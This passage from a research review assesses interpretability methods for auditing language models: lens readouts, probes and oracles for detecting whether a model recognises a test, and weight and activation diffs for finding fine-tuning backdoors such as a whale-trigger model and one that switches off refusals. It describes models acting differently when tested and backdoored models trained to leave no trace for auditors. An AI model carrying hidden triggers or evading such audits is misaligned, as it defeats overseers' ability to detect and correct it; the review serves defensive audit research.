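An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of words can matter this much. Suppose that on an exam question the lens gives *exam* a probability of 3% and *fake* 0.01%, and that on a real conversation it gives them 0.1% and 0.02%. If the list contains only *fake*, the real conversation gets a higher score for being a test than the exam question does. Adding *exam* to the list reverses the order. The words that Gurnee and colleagues removed in the blackmail scenario mostly describe an invented situation, and an exam question isn't invented in that sense. A low score may therefore mean the list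 lacks the right words, even if the lens reads the state correctly.

The extended version also subtracts the score of words about deployment, which may explain part of the improvement. The 0.717 is probably optimistic, because it is the best of 22 ways of scoring the lens at the best of 11 positions. The best probe and the best oracle question benefit from a similar selection. The oracle scored 0.580 when the researchers switched off its special training and again picked the best question, so the training added little.

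The BBH results are unreliable for another reason. Each prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, better than any readout in the table. Without BBH, the medians are 0.519 and 0.657 for the two word lists, 0.527 for the probe and 0.562 for the oracle.

Four of the probe directions contrast descriptions of evaluation with descriptions of deployment, and one of these came from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The four had median AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and all were below chance on WildChat.

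Adding another of these four directions to the model's states still changed how often the symbol appeared. On the harmful requests, pushing the states towards evaluation raised the rate from 5% to 41%, and pushing them towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. So a direction can control a behaviour without predicting when it will occur.

The poor predictions have at least two possible explanations besides poor readouts. The model may recognise some tests only during its reasoning, after the position where the readouts worked best. Training may also have linked test-like wording to the symbol without using the original model's representation of being tested. Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting an easy one, since the model relies on conspicuous cues and openly signals the answer later. Even here, none of the three methods is reliable enough to determine whether a model recognised a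 particular conversation as a test.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who also has the model from before the suspicious training can compare the two models to look for what the training changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses this comparison to search for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. One of its models mentions whales when the prompt contains a certain code and otherwise answers normally.

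Each method in the study compares the two models' weights, their internal states on ordinary text, or their output probabilities. The methods that compare weights or states turn the differences into directions in the residual stream, then decode those directions into words with the logit lens, the J-lens or the J++ lens. The study scores each method by how high it ranks a word that names the hidden behaviour among 72,558 candidates.

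The best method, which decoded the weight differences with the J++ lens, ranked a word naming or related to what the model concealed in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For the whale model, *whale* or a related word ranked 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and first with the J++ lens. Within a single layer, the J-lens usually ranked the right word higher than the logit lens did. But it also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers, and these ranked above the right word when the study combined the layers.

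Reading the output probabilities worked just as well on the whale model. However, some versions of the backdoored models had learned to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, and comparing their outputs or internal states mostly failed. Other changes hid the whale backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the output and state comparisons, so no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

The study also included a control model for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts and triggers but with normal answers. For one backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their ranking showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. Without the control, the refusal words would have looked like a successful detection.

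These results may overstate how well the methods would work in real audits. The study scores the methods with target words that an auditor wouldn't have. Even for the whale model, the other nine words in the winning method's top ten were fragments and common words such as "the" and "for". Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and the methods might not detect a smaller share among the other changes. All the models had 4 billion parameters and came from one family.

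### A lead or a finding?

A readout can be a useful source of hypotheses even if it is often wrong. If one of five suggested words is the secret, an auditor can test all five in a few minutes. If a list of differences includes *whale*, the auditor can look for what makes the model talk about whales. A wrong suggestion mainly wastes time, but suggestions can also distract the auditor. In the October 2025 tests, logit-lens tokens lowered the auditor's score for the hidden instruction on ordinary prompts from 23.7 to 18.5.

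To use a readout as evidence that a model is concealing something, we need to know how often it raises false alarms, but most of these studies compare each organism with only one or a few clean models. Suppose a lens shows suspicious words in 90% of models with a hidden aim and 5% of models without one. If one model in a hundred has a hidden aim, only about 15% of the models the lens flags will have one, because models without a hidden aim are so much more common that they produce most of the flags.

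A second test can raise that figure considerably. If it gives a positive result for 80% of the flagged models that have a hidden aim and 5% of those that don't, a model that tests positive on both has about a 74% chance of having one. This calculation assumes the two tests err independently, which may not be true of two lenses reading the same states. Prefilling the model's reply, inspecting its training data, or removing the direction and watching how the model behaves would be a better second test than another lens.
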